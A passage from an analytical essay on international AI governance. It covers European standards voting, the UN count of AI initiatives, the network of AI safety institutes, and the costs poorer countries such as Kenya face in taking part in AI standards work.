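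Türkiye has the largest population of any CEN member, but the decisive count includes only the 29 members in the European Economic Area, so it leaves out Türkiye's vote. Türkiye could also have to adopt a standard it opposed. If all 29 voted yes and the other five members voted no, supporters would have 85% of the votes and 73% of the population. The standard would pass both the full count and the count of the 29, so it would bind every member. If Spain also voted no, supporters would have less than the required 65% of the population in the full count, but still enough support among the 29. The standard would then bind those 29 countries, including Spain, but not Türkiye.

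Kenya has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but it could have some influence through ISO. Before writing a standard, CEN and CENELEC have to check whether published international work would be acceptable in Europe. SC 42 also has a group for cooperation with the European AI committee. If an ISO text meets the requirements of EU law, a Kenyan comment on it might therefore end up in a European standard.

### The UN count of AI initiatives

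The UN's finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven AI initiatives comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, published in September 2024. The seven were:

- the OECD's AI principles and the G20's, both from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
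- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

The better-known half of the finding is that only seven countries took part in all seven initiatives. That follows almost automatically from this choice of initiatives, because one was a G7 statement, which excluded every country outside the G7. The figure of 118, about 61% of the UN's members, is more informative because several of the other initiatives were open to more countries.

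The count also gives signing a finished declaration the same weight as drafting a treaty, although participation matters more in drafting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the 11 states outside the Council of Europe that negotiated its AI convention. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members. None were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final.

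WAICO has a wide membership and has since given some of the absent countries a vote, but neither ISO nor the EU has to follow its decisions.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. These institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. Kenya was the only African founder and the only one that was not rich.

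The network is voluntary, and no treaty gives outsiders a right to join, so a government that wants to take part presumably needs the existing members' agreement. China was not among the founders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a forum based in China, credits the United States with promoting the network and mentions its joint tests of frontier models.

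Joint testing can use models that are already public. The network's first exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. It was useful practice for a new institute because members could compare methods and find out why their results differed, but it did not give Kenya early warning about an unreleased model.

An institute usually needs an agreement with the developer to get that kind of access. Britain was a founding member and has one of the most experienced institutes, yet Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without first letting the British institute test it. This suggests that membership does not give institutes a right to test models before release.

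National law offers little help. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the jurisdictions' evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on their findings. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers, but a developer might respond by leaving a small market.

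### Cost, expertise and the interests of those present

Standards committees have good reason to rely on specialists. If a standard sets a test that doesn't work, companies may get certificates for unsafe systems, however many countries voted for it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions and organisation. A government with only one person who understands model testing may need that person at home instead of at committee meetings.

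Taking part is also expensive, and following the drafting costs more than attending the main meetings. Sending two people to SC 42's two plenary meetings each year would cost $16,000, assuming $4,000 per person per trip. Most of the drafting takes place in ten working groups, and following them all would cost another $100,000 a year if it took a quarter of the time of ten experts, each paid $40,000 a year. A large technology company can easily afford this, but a poor country's institute might have to choose one or two groups. The ISO/IEC Directives count experts' time and travel in the total cost of a standard and encourage remote participation, which saves the airfare but not the salaries.

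Poorer countries do attend some standards meetings, so cost and expertise can't be the whole explanation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes security standards for AI agents in a committee called Study Group 17. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 government delegations at the committee's June 2026 meeting came from World Bank client countries, including 17 from sub-Saharan Africa. Client countries include large economies such as China and Brazil, and attendance does not prove influence, but few other AI meetings have a similar mix of countries. Governments already send officials to the ITU for its work on telephones and radio frequencies, which may make it easier for them to join its work on AI.

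Unfortunately for these countries, the ITU is not one of the three bodies whose standards can give a product the presumption of conformity in the EU.

Rules can favour the people who write them even when nobody acts in bad faith. SC 42 designed ISO/IEC 42001 to match ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard that is one of the best-selling standards of either ISO or IEC. Companies that already follow the older standard can reuse much of their paperwork and many of their procedures. A start-up that has neither certificate has to build everything from scratch. The choice was sensible for the companies that committee members knew best, but a committee with more members from Kenya or Bangladesh might have spent more time on a simpler version for small firms.

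Exporters in poor countries also benefit from copying the established approach, because foreign buyers recognise it and one certificate may replace a separate inspection by each customer. A start-up in Nairobi might lose more from having no international standard than from having one that suits Siemens better. The greater danger is that buyers demand the full certificate where a cheaper check would do. A hospital, for example, could accept independent test results from a small supplier.

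### Help for poorer members

ISO encourages twinning, in which an experienced institute works with one from a developing country, for example by sharing the leadership of a committee. Other programmes pay for travel and training. It is difficult to measure how much these programmes help, because organisers can easily count attendees but can't easily tell whether any of them changed a standard. Useful measures would include how many of a country's technical comments the committee accepted, whether the country began to lead projects, and whether it kept participating after the funding ended.

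Attendance can lapse quickly. Zimbabwe took part in JTC 1's meetings of May 2024 and May 2025, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) does not list it among the participants for May 2026. Paying one Zimbabwean engineer to work on a single standard from first draft to final vote might therefore do more than paying several officials to attend one meeting each. That engineer could also supply the technical reasons that a vote against a draft needs in order to count.

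Making standards free to read would also help, because ISO sells most of its standards and a company cannot follow one without knowing what it requires. In 2023, SC 42 supported making its standard on AI terms and concepts free.

Governments could also give more standards work to a body that poorer countries already attend. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and suggested the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. African countries would then start with an established presence in the committee. But American, Chinese and European companies would still employ most of the engineers, and the EU would have to change its law before an ITU standard could open its market as a European standard does.
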